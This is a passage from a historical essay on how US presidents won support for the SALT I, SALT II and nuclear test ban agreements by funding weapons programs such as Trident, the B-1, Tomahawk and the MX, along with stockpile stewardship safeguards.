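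- A missile defense for Washington, which the ABM Treaty allowed. The budget contained money for preparation but not for construction.
- More military research, closer monitoring of Soviet compliance, and preparations in case the agreements collapsed.

Closer monitoring and readiness for a collapse closely resembled safeguards from 1963.

Laird's changes did not raise the defense budget at first. Philip Odeen, an aide to Kissinger, estimated that cutting back Safeguard would reduce spending by about $700 million in the coming fiscal year. The new work Laird proposed would cost about $168 million, leaving a net saving of more than $500 million. But by early 1974 the administration was asking for $1.3 billion for Trident and $500 million for the B-1 in a single budget, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*.

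Laird's public threat annoyed the White House. In mid-June Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon that Laird had linked ratification to the B-1 and Trident "very directly", according to the State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President’s Assistant*. Nixon wanted both weapons but thought the link was a mistake. He feared it would start "a hell of a fight" with senators such as J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee. Rogers also worried that Senator Henry Jackson, on the other side of the debate, might say the Senate should wait for the defense budget before approving anything.

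They settled on a softer line. Rogers would testify that the agreements and the weapons were each justified on their own merits and that the administration strongly supported both. But Nixon did not tell Laird to stop, and remarked that Laird had been "talking to his constituency". When Nixon briefed five congressional committees that month, he said he was not asking them to accept his decision on "blind faith", according to the Nixon Foundation's *RN Briefs Congressional Officials on Arms Reduction* (2011).

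Some witnesses thought Laird was right to insist. William Van Cleave, a political scientist who had advised the American delegation, opposed the agreements but expected the Senate to approve them. Van Cleave (1972), in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, said that anyone who found the new weapons inconsistent with arms control should blame the agreements for making them necessary. In his view, the agreements allowed the Soviet threat to grow while taking away some of the ways to protect American missiles. He wanted senators to vote "Yes, but" and to express the "but" in their votes on defense money.

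The Senate was handling the two subjects at the same time. John Stennis, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, opened the July 25 hearing at which Van Cleave spoke, then excused himself to manage the military procurement bill on the Senate floor.

### What Congress paid for

Each agreement passed with only two senators voting against it. Jackson won his amendment, which called for equal numbers in any later treaty. Laird's conditions had more mixed results.

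Trident met the most resistance. Senators William Proxmire and Allen Ellender, both Democrats, saw no reason for an expensive accelerated program. Others suspected that the administration wanted the submarine mainly as something to trade with the Soviet Union. Laird denied this and defended Trident as a hedge against Soviet efforts to counter the existing submarines. Even the secretary of the Air Force complained, worried that the Navy was taking a growing share of the budget.

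Congress nevertheless funded the faster Trident schedule and the B-1, even as it cut the Pentagon's overall request by about $7 billion, to $74.4 billion in new spending authority. It increased military research funding by $326 million from the year before, rather than the $1.2 billion the administration wanted. It gave the submarine cruise missile $4 million of the $20 million requested.

Congress also refused to pay for the defense of Washington, although the United States had shaped the ABM Treaty partly around that site. Laird and the Chiefs had recommended the site, and Laird had assured Nixon that Congress would support it as part of an agreement. Nixon said he had never wanted to build it. In June Kissinger called the decision to ask for it "one major mistake we made in this bloody negotiation". He believed that the United States could otherwise have held out for a second defended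 missile field, at Malmstrom in Montana, which he considered more useful.

The timing favored the president. Nixon signed the defense spending law on October 28, almost three months after the Senate approved the ABM Treaty. Once the Senate had voted, Laird and the Chiefs could no longer withhold their support, and they had to rely on Congress to fund the new weapons.

### Did SALT I cause the spending?

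Kissinger said the administration had promised only what it was determined to do anyway. For the two largest programs, the dates support his claim. Packard approved the faster schedule for the Trident submarine in December 1971, and Nixon sent Congress the budget containing it in January 1972, four months before the summit. Work on the B-1 bomber was also already under way. George McGovern, the Democratic candidate for president, wanted to cut defense spending by tens of billions of dollars and end work on the B-1, but even he planned to continue developing the new submarine.

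Trident came before the summit, but the SALT talks had begun in 1969 and probably helped to speed it up. Laird proposed early money for the submarine in a letter about the negotiations, and that December he told Nixon that the accelerated program was essential to them. He wanted a stronger bargaining position against the Soviet Union, and the need for Senate votes came later.

The June conditions may have done more to protect Trident and the B-1 than to start them. Congress was looking for savings as the Vietnam War wound down, and an arms agreement gave it another reason to cut. At a meeting with his advisers in early 1973, Nixon complained that "euphoria about SALT One" was leading legislators to think they could spend less on defense. The Chiefs had feared the same thing in 1963. At the 1973 meeting, Elliot Richardson, who had succeeded Laird, said the Pentagon had "already justified"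 the B-1 and Trident to Congress and should be able to proceed. This suggests the arguments of 1972 had some lasting value, though no vote shows that Congress would have stopped either program without them.

It is also hard to say what the United States would have spent without an agreement. Nixon had suggested publicly that it would need another $15 billion a year, as Van Cleave reminded the senators. In private, he did not believe Congress would pay for that much. He told Rogers that a $20 billion increase to catch up with the Soviet Union was "totally unrealistic", and that the Chiefs themselves were "flatly against" a crash program to build submarines. SALT I left the administration's existing plans mostly intact and gave the Pentagon a new argument for them. If Nixon's private view was right, the agreement neither prevented nor caused a huge buildup.

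The cruise missile is the exception, because its first money came only after the summit.

### Bargaining chips

Officials also defended new weapons as "bargaining chips" that the United States could give up in later talks. This approach had clearly worked once, with missile defense. The Soviet Union wanted to limit missile defenses, and Laird kept pressing Congress to fund Safeguard during the talks, telling Nixon that it was "the major lever we have on the Soviets". In early 1973 Kissinger said that the ongoing missile-defense program was "the only reason we got the SALT One agreement". The United States gave up most of Safeguard under the treaty, and Laird ordered the Army to stop construction at Malmstrom the day Nixon signed it.

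Trident and the B-1 were less useful for bargaining. Kissinger told the same meeting that they gave the United States some leverage, but none over the number of weapons on each side. The new submarines and bombers would replace older ones, and because each cost so much, the total force would shrink as they entered service. The Soviet Union had little reason to make concessions in return for a reduction that the United States was already planning.

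The administration also seemed unwilling to trade the Trident submarine. When Kissinger reviewed possible limits on throw weight, the total load that a country's missiles can carry, he called 6.5 million pounds ideal because it would force deep Soviet cuts without constraining the United States. He warned that a limit of about four million pounds would begin to affect Trident. He was looking for a proposal that would spare the submarine, so he was not treating it as a real bargaining chip, which a government will give up in return for enough concessions.

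*Time* reported that by 1974 the administration was again describing new weapons as bargaining chips to get the stalled SALT II talks moving. The administration added that it might need the weapons even more if the talks failed, which implied that the United States should build them either way. The new defense secretary, James Schlesinger, had inherited Trident, its two new missiles and the B-1 bomber. According to the OSD Historical Office, he found some of these programs too expensive but decided to adapt what was already in development rather than start again.

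The United States never traded either weapon for a Soviet concession. The Navy put its first Trident submarine into service in 1981, about three years later than Laird had planned. President Carter canceled production of the B-1 in 1977 without getting anything from the Soviet Union in return. President Reagan revived it, and *Gains and Gaps in Strategic Forces* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985) reported that the Air Force received its first operational B-1B in June 1985.

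MIRVs, which Packard had refused to give up, caused trouble sooner. They gave the United States an advantage in 1972, but the Soviet Union's larger missiles would be able to carry more warheads once its engineers mastered the technology. Kissinger told the 1973 meeting that rejecting limits on American MIRVs four years earlier had been "a very wise decision". He then said the United States had perhaps a year and a half to get control of the Soviet program, after which an agreement would be impossible to verify.

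### The cruise missile that became Tomahawk

The Navy carried a nuclear-armed cruise missile called Regulus on ships and submarines from 1955 to 1964 and retired it when the Polaris ballistic missile arrived, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Weapon Choice*. Interest in cruise missiles revived in 1967, after an Egyptian missile sank the Israeli destroyer *Elath*. The Navy began work on Harpoon, a short-range anti-ship missile. Officers who flew from aircraft carriers saw Harpoon as a competitor, so its designers limited its range to win their support.

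In 1971 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, suggested to Laird that the United States could make a new long-range missile from parts that already existed or soon would. Small turbofan engines would give the missile range, and a system that compared the ground below with a stored map would guide it. Foster thought that putting such missiles on submarines would add "more deterrent per dollar" than any other plan he had. This account comes from a chapter by Gregory Engel, a Navy commander, in Hayes and Smith's *The Politics of Naval Innovation* (1994).

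Laird tried to start the program in January 1972 with extra money from that year's budget, but Congress never provided it. In June, weeks after the summit, he unexpectedly asked for $20 million for a missile he described only vaguely. He thought the Navy might put it on its ten oldest ballistic-missile submarines, according to the Naval Submarine League. The Navy's leaders opposed that because converting them would cost too much.

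Engel could not establish whether Laird valued the missile for itself or as a bargaining chip. Many people in the Navy were sure it was a chip. Walter Locke, an officer who was working on cruise missiles, remembered that people saw it as something for the SALT talks that made the hawks in Congress feel good. That June a captain on the naval staff telephoned Locke and told him to "do the right thing" with the new money, meaning that he should spend it on work the Navy could use after the program ended. The Pentagon expected the program to end within a year.

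On this account, the $20 million was almost purely compensation. The Navy had not asked for the missile and did not expect to keep it. The money bought goodwill from legislators who thought SALT I had conceded too much. Kissinger gave a more strategic explanation in a 1979 interview. He said cruise missiles would allow the United States to catch up in numbers, or at least appear able to, when the Interim Agreement expired after five years.

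Congress gave the program $4 million in its first year but only $2.59 million in its second. In 1973 the House Appropriations Committee told the Pentagon to stop developing the long-range nuclear version and work on an anti-ship missile instead.

The nuclear cruise missile survived because several groups found a use for it. Officers who wanted a longer-range anti-ship missile had trouble getting funding, and in 1973 they admitted that they had no urgent military need for one. But it could share a design with the nuclear missile, so the nuclear program could pay for most of the development. An earlier history quoted by Engel calls the arrangement "a marriage of convenience". Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, had wanted a large new submarine to carry a bigger cruise missile. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, the chief of naval operations, opposed the submarine because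 of its cost. Wind-tunnel tests then showed that a missile small enough for an ordinary torpedo tube could fly far enough. Rickover's side gave up the new submarine in return for more attack submarines of the existing class and continued work on the missile.

Locke, who became program manager in December 1972, also persuaded the Pentagon to make the missile fit every likely launcher, which ended a long argument over which submarine should carry it. The missile would serve both for nuclear strikes on land targets and for war at sea.

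The program also had a powerful sponsor in William Clements, who became deputy secretary of defense in 1973. He was looking for new technology that promised a large return at low cost, and Engel gives him much of the credit for the missile's survival. By early 1974 the administration wanted $125 million for cruise missiles that submarines or aircraft could launch. In 1977 the Pentagon put the Navy's missile, now called Tomahawk, and the Air Force's air-launched missile under one office, and began work on a ground-launched version.

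Tomahawk therefore got its first money because of SALT I, but the United States would probably have built a cruise missile eventually even without the treaty. The technology was ready by 1972, and the Air Force had its own reason to want one, because Soviet air defenses were making the B-52 more vulnerable. The 1972 request gave the Navy an earlier start and an office with a reason to continue the program.

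The features that saved the program also made the missile very hard to limit. Satellites can count silos and the large launch tubes on ballistic-missile submarines, but they cannot see what is in a torpedo tube or tell whether a cruise missile carries a nuclear warhead. In October 1976, Paul Doty, Albert Carnesale and Michael Nacht warned in *Foreign Affairs* that countries could deploy cruise missiles in "large and unverifiable numbers" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2010). They thought only a negotiated limit was likely to prevent this.

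Kissinger did try to use the cruise missile in negotiations. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Uncontrollable Tomahawk* (1985), he offered to limit its range to 3,000 kilometers before the missile existed, then pushed for a program to support the offer. In Moscow in January 1976, he argued for 375 cruise missiles in response to a Soviet plan to build 300 Backfire bombers. By then he was using the missile to balance a Soviet weapon, and his terms would have let the United States keep it.

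The SALT II treaty of 1979 limited each heavy bomber to 20 long-range cruise missiles. A separate protocol limited sea-launched cruise missiles to a range of 600 kilometers, but only until the end of 1981. The range limit was a real concession because the Navy's Tomahawk could fly much farther, but it only delayed the missile.

The U.S. Naval Institute's *Tomahawk Implications Strategic Tactical Mix* (1982) quotes W. Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, who argued that thousands of small nuclear cruise missiles would make existing arms-control agreements obsolete and "future agreements impossible". He was wrong about future agreements, because the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range ground-launched cruise missiles in 1987. The sea-launched version stayed in service, and the Navy first fired it in combat in January 1991, against Iraq.

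## SALT II in 1979: a rising price and no vote

President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on June 18, 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later, according to the reference page *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Nixon had won support for SALT I mostly with weapons he already wanted, but Carter approved a missile he disliked and a larger defense budget than he had planned. The Senate never voted on SALT II.

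### Why Carter started at a disadvantage

Carter alarmed the military a month before he took office. At a briefing in December 1976, he asked the Joint Chiefs what it would take to cut the US arsenal from more than 1,600 missiles to 200. The room fell silent, and some of the officers present leaked the remark within hours, according to *Forced Conversion* (Mini 2010), a history of Carter's relations with the military. In his inaugural address, Carter called the elimination of all nuclear weapons "our ultimate goal".

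Carter hoped for a quick agreement that would make deep cuts possible, according to *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (American Diplomacy, 1996). He set aside a nearly finished treaty inherited from President Ford and in March 1977 proposed much larger reductions. The proposal failed, and the talks took two more years.

That same year Carter canceled the B-1 bomber. Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, later called the decision "politically costly" because critics took it as evidence that Carter was soft on defense and disarming unilaterally. The B-1 had been part of the compensation for SALT I, so senators may have wanted firmer promises for SALT II.

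By September 1979, Strom Thurmond, a Republican from South Carolina, had placed a long list of complaints in the Congressional Record. Besides canceling the B-1 bomber, Carter had ended production of the Minuteman III missile, canceled deployment of the neutron warhead, vetoed a nuclear-powered aircraft carrier and delayed the MX, a new land-based missile.

The treaty answered one objection to SALT I. The framework Carter inherited met Henry Jackson's demand for equal numbers by limiting each side to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, including no more than 1,320 systems with multiple warheads. But Thurmond complained that the treaty let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large missiles while the United States could have none, and that it did not count the Soviet Backfire bomber.

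The Democrats controlled the Senate, but several of them were hawks. Two days after the November 1978 elections, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, calculated that the administration needed to keep every vote it had and win 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

### The bargain with the Joint Chiefs

On December 19, 1978, when Carter was about to settle both the final American positions on SALT II and the next defense budget, the Chiefs met him at their own request to discuss the two together. General David Jones, their chairman, told him that the most important thing was "to get started on building a survivable ICBM system", meaning the MX. The Chiefs wanted a missile that could survive a Soviet first strike because Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to destroy the Minuteman force in its silos.

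Carter assured them that the treaty allowed the MX and that he could get Congress to approve an expensive system for moving it around. He conceded less on money. When Jones said the budget left out many important programs, Carter replied that he would be lucky to hold it at the level already set, and soon left the room.

The Chiefs voted on the treaty on April 28, 1979. Jones and the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force supported it, but General Louis Wilson, the commandant of the Marine Corps, did not. The others kept his dissent quiet, and he retired before he would have had to testify. Just before Carter left for Vienna, the Chiefs sent him a memo pledging their support.

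On June 8, 1979, ten days before the SALT II signing, the White House announced that Carter had decided to build the MX missile. The United States would build the largest version that the treaty permitted and make it mobile. A list of documents in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* shows that the National Security Council had discussed strategic arms on June 4 and 5.

The public explanation for the MX decision did not mention the Chiefs. Granum (1979), in *Remarks by the Deputy Press Secretary on the President's Decision*, said the MX would preserve the mix of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, and would make deeper cuts more likely in a later treaty, SALT III. The government could adjust the number of missiles depending on how those talks progressed. Officials had made similar bargaining-chip arguments for new weapons after SALT I.

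Mini ties the missile to the treaty much more directly, writing that Carter agreed to the costly mobile basing once it became clear that the Chiefs would support SALT II only if MX development continued. Carter, who had cut the program's funding in his first budget, later recalled feeling "nauseated" by the decision. Howard Fish, a general who had run the Pentagon's arms sales, thought Jones had treated ratification as inevitable and tried to get as much as possible in return, including the MX and a bigger budget.

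Four of the five Chiefs had voted for the treaty six weeks before the announcement, so it did not win them over, though Carter's assurance in December may have helped. The MX also had a military purpose that did not depend on the treaty. SALT II probably had more effect on when Carter approved the MX, and how much he was willing to spend on it, than on whether the United States would eventually build a new land-based missile.

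Kreps and colleagues quote an anonymous Pentagon official who wrote that the Chiefs had used the treaty as "a tacit lever" to strengthen American defenses, and that the administration had obtained their support through "a silent bargaining process". The rest of the evidence fits this account. Nobody seems to have written down an exchange of the MX for the Chiefs' endorsement, but each side knew what the other wanted.

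The Chiefs also got some help with the treaty's terms. They cared a great deal about limiting production of the Backfire bomber, and at Vienna Carter refused to sign until Brezhnev agreed to put limits in writing. They lost on cruise missiles, where Carter accepted restrictions that covered conventional as well as nuclear weapons.

In July the Chiefs told the Senate that the treaty was "modest but useful", a phrase they had taken a long time to agree on. In private, Jones called it "fatally flawed" but "better than nothing". He told the Foreign Relations Committee that the Chiefs were "unambiguous" about the need for more defense spending even with the treaty in force.

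### Nunn's price

Carter still needed the support of a respected hawk in the Senate. Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, was planning to run for president, and White House aides predicted that he would "make the Administration pay a huge and well-publicized price" for his support. Baker came out against the treaty on June 27.

That left Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia. White House aides thought he might be one of the few senators who could counter Jackson, and they expected several undecided colleagues to follow him. One of them, Lawton Chiles of Florida, told a reporter that senators looked for somebody they could trust because SALT was so complicated that "it hurts your head".

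Nunn had questions about verification, but he cared more about the defense budget. On July 25 he said he could support the treaty if Carter committed to substantially higher spending, and asked for about $7 billion more. On August 2 he, Jackson and John Tower, a Texas Republican, wrote to Carter asking for "real increases of at least 4 to 5 percent" a year, on top of inflation.

Carter had promised the NATO allies 3 percent growth soon after taking office, and they had made the same pledge, as he recalled in a speech that December. Only the extra one or two percentage points can therefore count as new compensation for the treaty. But in late 1978 some White House aides argued that the promise applied only to forces for Europe, which would have reduced growth in the whole budget to about 1 percent. Pentagon officials warned through the press that conservative senators, whose votes the treaty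 needed, would see such accounting as weakness. The treaty may have helped the Pentagon hold Carter to his original promise before Nunn asked for more.

At first Carter publicly opposed the increase, saying two days after Nunn's offer that he would never raise defense spending "just to get" votes for SALT. Nunn was asking for more than the Pentagon had requested. Vance was more accommodating and told senators that the 1981 budget would contain a substantial increase. "I smell ratification," a Senate opponent of the treaty told the *Washington Post*.

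In September Carter wrote to leading senators that he would support 3 percent but could not support 5 percent "at this time". Nunn and Ernest Hollings, a Democrat from South Carolina, took the matter to the Senate floor. On September 18 the Senate voted 55 to 42 for their plan. The vote was largely symbolic, but Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, soon said that the "door was open" to larger increases. On October 5 the administration previewed a five-year plan that went part of the way. Mini gives the competing proposals for real growth:

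| Proposal | Fiscal 1980 | Fiscal 1981 | Fiscal 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, early September | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Senate vote, September 18 | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Carter, October 5 | 3% | 3% | 5% |

On December 12 Carter announced a further increase, which Kreps and colleagues put at around 4 percent, while Mini describes the 1981 budget as growing by 5 percent. By either figure, Carter had moved most of the way to Nunn's demand in less than five months.

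Nunn still wanted more. On December 17 he and 18 other senators wrote to Carter about "the ongoing slippage" in America's military position. By then Nunn knew that pressure worked, and a president who makes a budget promise in exchange for support has no guarantee that the other side won't ask for more.

### Objections to paying for arms control with arms

In March 1979, before Nunn named his terms, Senators George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire urged Carter not to violate the spirit of SALT by increasing weapons that the treaty did not cover. Carter also needed votes from their side, and a larger defense budget might lose him some of them.

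Edmund Muskie, who had made a similar complaint about the 1972 agreements, led the opposition to the September spending plan. He told the Senate that the "surge" of interest in large defense increases had begun only with the SALT hearings. He said government agencies were drawing up "wish lists" because they sensed that money was available. According to the Congressional Record, he also thought inflation was a greater threat to national security than the state of the armed forces. He pointed out that the United States and its NATO allies together spent about $218 billion a year on defense, against $188 billion for the Soviet Union and its allies.

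Nunn replied that inflation had soared while defense spending was falling. He argued that 5 percent growth would be a good start but not enough, and that without a stronger effort meaningful arms control would become "virtually impossible to negotiate". He saw the spending as necessary for successful arms control and also made it a condition of his vote.

Some observers thought the treaty would speed up the competition. A week before the signing, *Der Spiegel*'s *Salt II: the great illusion of disarmament* (1979) called it "primarily a fresh incentive to a new round of the arms race".

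The White House also worried about how a deal would look. A September memo to Vice President Walter Mondale discussed the political risks of appearing to buy ratification, especially when high inflation was squeezing domestic programs. Officials therefore insisted that the treaty had not caused the increases. The administration's line that spring, reprinted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, was that all the planned increases, and many more, "would still be needed" without SALT.

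Leslie Gelb, a State Department official, put figures on this claim. He expected spending on strategic nuclear forces to rise by 20 to 40 percent with the treaty and 50 to 60 percent without it. John Lehman, a critic of the treaty, answered that the necessary programs would fit within 3 percent real growth, measured from the budget Carter inherited, before he cut it. Both estimates appear in the Heritage Foundation's *SALT II: The Basic Arguments* (1979), a collection of quotations from each side. They are advocates' forecasts, and they depend heavily on what the Soviet Union would have built without a treaty.

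In December Brown told senators that the new budget "was not put together to sell SALT". Years later he acknowledged that the administration had raised defense spending in the second half of Carter's term to get the treaty approved. In a later interview, Carter said that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to extract promises of more spending. Carter added that he "didn't particularly object to that".

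### From the brigade in Cuba to Afghanistan

While Carter and Nunn were bargaining, news broke around the start of September that a Soviet combat brigade was stationed in Cuba, which made the treaty harder to defend. The brigade had been there since the missile crisis of 1962, but American officials had overlooked the old intelligence reports of it. Frank Church, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, demanded that the brigade leave before the Senate continued considering the treaty.

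The brigade had little military importance, but it delayed the hearings for weeks. It also raised doubts about verification, since the government had apparently lost track of Soviet troops close to Florida. On October 1 Carter told the country that the brigade posed no threat.

In early November Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran and took hostages. The Foreign Relations Committee nevertheless approved the treaty that month by 9 votes to 6. In December the Armed Services Committee issued a report by Jackson concluding that the treaty was not in the country's security interests. Nunn voted against releasing the report, and observers thought he was leaning toward ratification.

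Days later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. On January 3, 1980, Carter asked the Senate majority leader to delay consideration of the treaty. He did not give up on it at once, and in June his staff prepared for a meeting to review policy on ratification (Molander, Thomson and Ermath, 1980, *SCC Meeting on SALT/TNF*). The Chiefs also stood by their endorsement, and Jones told senators after the invasion that the agreement was still in the American interest.

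Kreps and colleagues argue that Carter came close to success, and that the invasion finally pushed the price of ratification too high. They cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who believed that the Senate would have approved the treaty in mid to late August. If Caldwell is right, the treaty's chances were best before Carter had conceded anything to Nunn beyond the 3 percent. That may be because senators expected him to give way, or because the extra spending mattered less than the lack of a crisis. The committee votes don't show whether Caldwell is right, since nine out of fifteen is short of two-thirds and Nunn never committed himself.

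### What outlived the treaty

The larger budget and the MX missile both went ahead. Carter had announced the missile before he signed the treaty, and the budget increase without waiting for a Senate vote. He made neither promise conditional on ratification, so neither lapsed when the treaty stalled.

Carter made his partial concession in October and announced the larger one on December 12, about two weeks before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The invasion therefore cannot explain the original increase. Carter emphasized this timing in 1980, when Republicans accused him of recognizing the Soviet threat too late.

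But even before the invasion, Carter was under pressure to raise defense spending for reasons other than the treaty. The services and their supporters in Congress had been fighting his budgets since 1977. In July 1978 a White House official warned him that the services had left important weapons, including the MX, out of their budget proposals or slowed them down, apparently expecting Congress to put the weapons back and raise the total. By mid-December 1979, polls found that more than 60 percent of Americans wanted higher defense spending and only 9 percent wanted less. Fuel prices and inflation were raising the military's costs, and Carter faced an election the following year.

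The bargain most likely affected the timing and size of the spending increase. It gave Nunn a deadline and something to withhold, and it helped move a reluctant president from 3 percent toward 5 percent during the autumn. The invasion then removed any chance that Carter would reverse the increase when the treaty failed. It also led to demands for more spending. Jones testified that the 1981 budget had been adequate when officials drew it up in November, but that the invasion required "another look".

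SALT II contributed less to the military buildup that followed than Mini suggests. He calls it the "supreme irony" of the treaty that Carter's attempt to reduce nuclear arms led to one of the largest peacetime buildups in American history. But his own account includes many other causes, and much of the buildup came under President Reagan, who had campaigned for it. The treaty's part in the MX decision is clearer, because Carter disliked the missile and the Chiefs had made it their first priority. In 1980 Brown told Congress that the commitment to build the MX and its mobile shelters was "very close to being irrevocable".

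## The 1996 test ban: safeguards funded without ratification

While Carter was bargaining over SALT II, his negotiators were working on a ban on all nuclear tests, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed. In April 1978 the Chiefs told the defense secretary that they still needed tests for purposes including finding and fixing faults, replacing aging warheads, and adapting existing designs to new missiles.

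Some Pentagon officials hoped that better technology would eventually make such tests unnecessary. The Chiefs objected that a decision as important as a test ban should not depend on "speculation as to future enhanced technological capabilities". But they had also indicated what they would want under a ban, writing in July 1977 that without underground testing, the laboratories' work would become critical to keeping a viable deterrent.

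Carter's talks produced no treaty. The next safeguards came in 1990, when the Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and were milder than those of 1963. The underground testing program now had to be "effective" rather than "aggressive", and the Senate kept President Ford's looser standard of readiness.

The promise to continue underground testing lasted two years. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a law that suspended testing for nine months. The law then allowed up to 15 tests for specific safety and reliability problems, and required a complete halt by September 30, 1996, if other countries had stopped. The United States had carried out its last test in September 1992. The Senate had declared in 1990 that testing should continue, but Congress could still stop it with an ordinary law.

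### The laboratories' offer

In the spring of 1993 the weapons laboratories asked Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's energy secretary, to approve all 15 tests. Los Alamos and Livermore, which design the nuclear parts of American warheads, wanted six each, and the other three were for Britain. O'Leary called a meeting to hear the arguments. One of the outsiders she invited was Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who opposed the tests. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) is his account of what happened.

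Von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired Livermore weapons expert, questioned the technical case for the tests. The 1992 law allowed safety tests only for adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. The laboratories had proposed only one such feature, a less sensitive explosive for submarine warheads, and the Navy had already rejected it. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, favored the tests because he thought Clinton would need the laboratory directors' support to get a test ban ratified, and that the tests were the way to win it.

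Al Narath, the director of Sandia, the third weapons laboratory, suggested another way. Von Hippel remembers him telling O'Leary, in effect, that the laboratories could agree with her if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing. The offer was remarkably frank, but von Hippel was paraphrasing from memory 26 years later. Narath also had less to lose than the other directors, because Sandia, which designs the warheads' electronics, depended less on nuclear tests.

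O'Leary decided against the tests. The secretaries of defense and state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs disagreed with her, but Clinton took her side and extended the moratorium in July 1993. That fall von Hippel joined the White House staff and found a colleague there enforcing a minimum budget of $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons program. The laboratories were to have great freedom in spending it. Each director also named the investments that he considered essential to supporting a test ban:

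- Livermore wanted the National Ignition Facility, which cost $3.5 billion. Its 192 lasers compress tiny pellets of hydrogen fuel to make them fuse.
- Los Alamos wanted a machine that takes X-ray images, from two angles, of a mock warhead core as explosives crush it.
- Sandia wanted a complex for research on very small electronic and mechanical parts.

### How stockpile stewardship works

In 1993 Congress set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain US nuclear weapons expertise. The National Academies say the program aims to keep the weapons safe and reliable, without nuclear testing, for as long as national policy requires them.

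The program had to deal with the aging of both the warheads and the experts who had designed and tested them. Plutonium, explosives and other materials in a warhead change over the years, and a replacement part may differ slightly from the original. Engineers could once settle doubts about such changes with a test. In the 1990s, confidence in the weapons depended on the judgment of these experts, who would soon retire. Victor Reis, the Energy Department official in charge, wanted scientists to develop new tools while those veterans could still help check them.

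Scientists inspect warheads from the stockpile and study how their materials age. They simulate explosions on computers and compare the results with data from old tests and from new experiments that each reproduce part of the process. In a "subcritical" experiment, for example, they compress plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States carried out 28 of these between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service.

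When a warhead's parts wear out, engineers refurbish it. They kept the W76, the most common warhead in the stockpile, as close to its original design as possible. They even restored the process for making one of its materials, Fogbank, because they could not be sure how a small change would affect the explosion. They also improved the system that supplies hydrogen gas to boost the explosion, which gave the warhead a larger margin against failure.

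Congress appropriated $68.9 billion for nuclear weapons activities from fiscal 1996 through 2008, or about $5.3 billion a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. On average, Congress provided 1.9 percent more than the administration requested. The money covered the plants that make and refurbish warheads as well as the laboratories, whose share in fiscal 2008 was $3.3 billion.

The laboratories acquired some of the world's most powerful computers, which von Hippel considers a better investment than the lasers. The National Ignition Facility did not produce more fusion energy than its lasers delivered until December 2022. But von Hippel calls the project a "lifeline" for Livermore, since some Clinton officials thought the country no longer needed two laboratories to design warheads.

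### Clinton's six safeguards

On August 11, 1995, Clinton announced that he would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small, and made his support conditional on six safeguards. He repeated them almost word for word when he sent the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the Senate in 1997. The Senate revised them slightly in 1999.

| Subject | 1963 | 1990 | 1995–1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
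| Testing or research | "Aggressive" underground testing | "Effective" underground testing within treaty limits | Stockpile stewardship, with experiments but no nuclear explosions |
| Laboratories | Modern facilities and research that keep scientists | Same | Nearly the same |
| Readiness | Ability to resume atmospheric tests promptly | Basic capability to resume banned tests | Basic capability to resume banned tests |
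| Monitoring | Better detection of violations | Research to improve monitoring | Research to improve monitoring |
| Intelligence | Knowledge of Soviet and Chinese programs, as part of the monitoring safeguard | Information on nuclear programs worldwide | Same |
| Withdrawal | None | None | Withdrawal if the weapons need testing |

The first safeguard changed the most. In 1963 the Chiefs wanted underground tests to "improve our weapons", whereas Clinton promised research to maintain "a high level of confidence" in the country's existing weapons.

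Under the sixth safeguard, which was new, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty and test a type of weapon critical to deterrence if officials could no longer certify it. In 1963 the Chiefs had worried mostly about a sudden Soviet violation, but now a fault in an American warhead could also end the country's participation. The Senate's version was firmer than Clinton's. The president would still decide whether testing was necessary, but would have to withdraw after determining that it was.

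Siegfried Hecker, the director of Los Alamos at the time, thought the withdrawal safeguard would be "exceedingly difficult" to use. In *Siegfried Hecker's Interview Part 3*, a conversation with the historian Richard Rhodes, he recalls worrying that a future director who lost confidence in a weapon would find it hard to tell the president. He credits General John Shalikashvili, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, with the solution of having the government ask about confidence in the weapons every year.

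### Did the directors' consent depend on the money?

The laboratory directors strongly influenced Clinton's decision. In the spring of 1995 they met military and Energy Department leaders in Omaha to discuss what they could learn from tests of different sizes. Hecker recalls that most of those present favored a limit of a few hundred tons, which would have been enough to improve confidence in the weapons but not to design new ones.

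Shalikashvili later asked the three directors whether they absolutely had to test to keep the existing weapons safe and reliable. Hecker replied that he could not say they did, but he also could not promise that the weapons would stay reliable without tests. Hecker believes that if the directors had answered yes, Shalikashvili would have recommended testing. They then discussed what managing without tests would require, including the stewardship program.

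In early August two Energy Department officials telephoned Hecker to ask whether he would support a complete ban. Later that month Hecker told his staff he had agreed to endorse the president's statement, provided that the safeguards were part of the strategy. This condition is strong evidence that his public support depended on the package. He described it at the time, when the laboratories still had to win most of the money.

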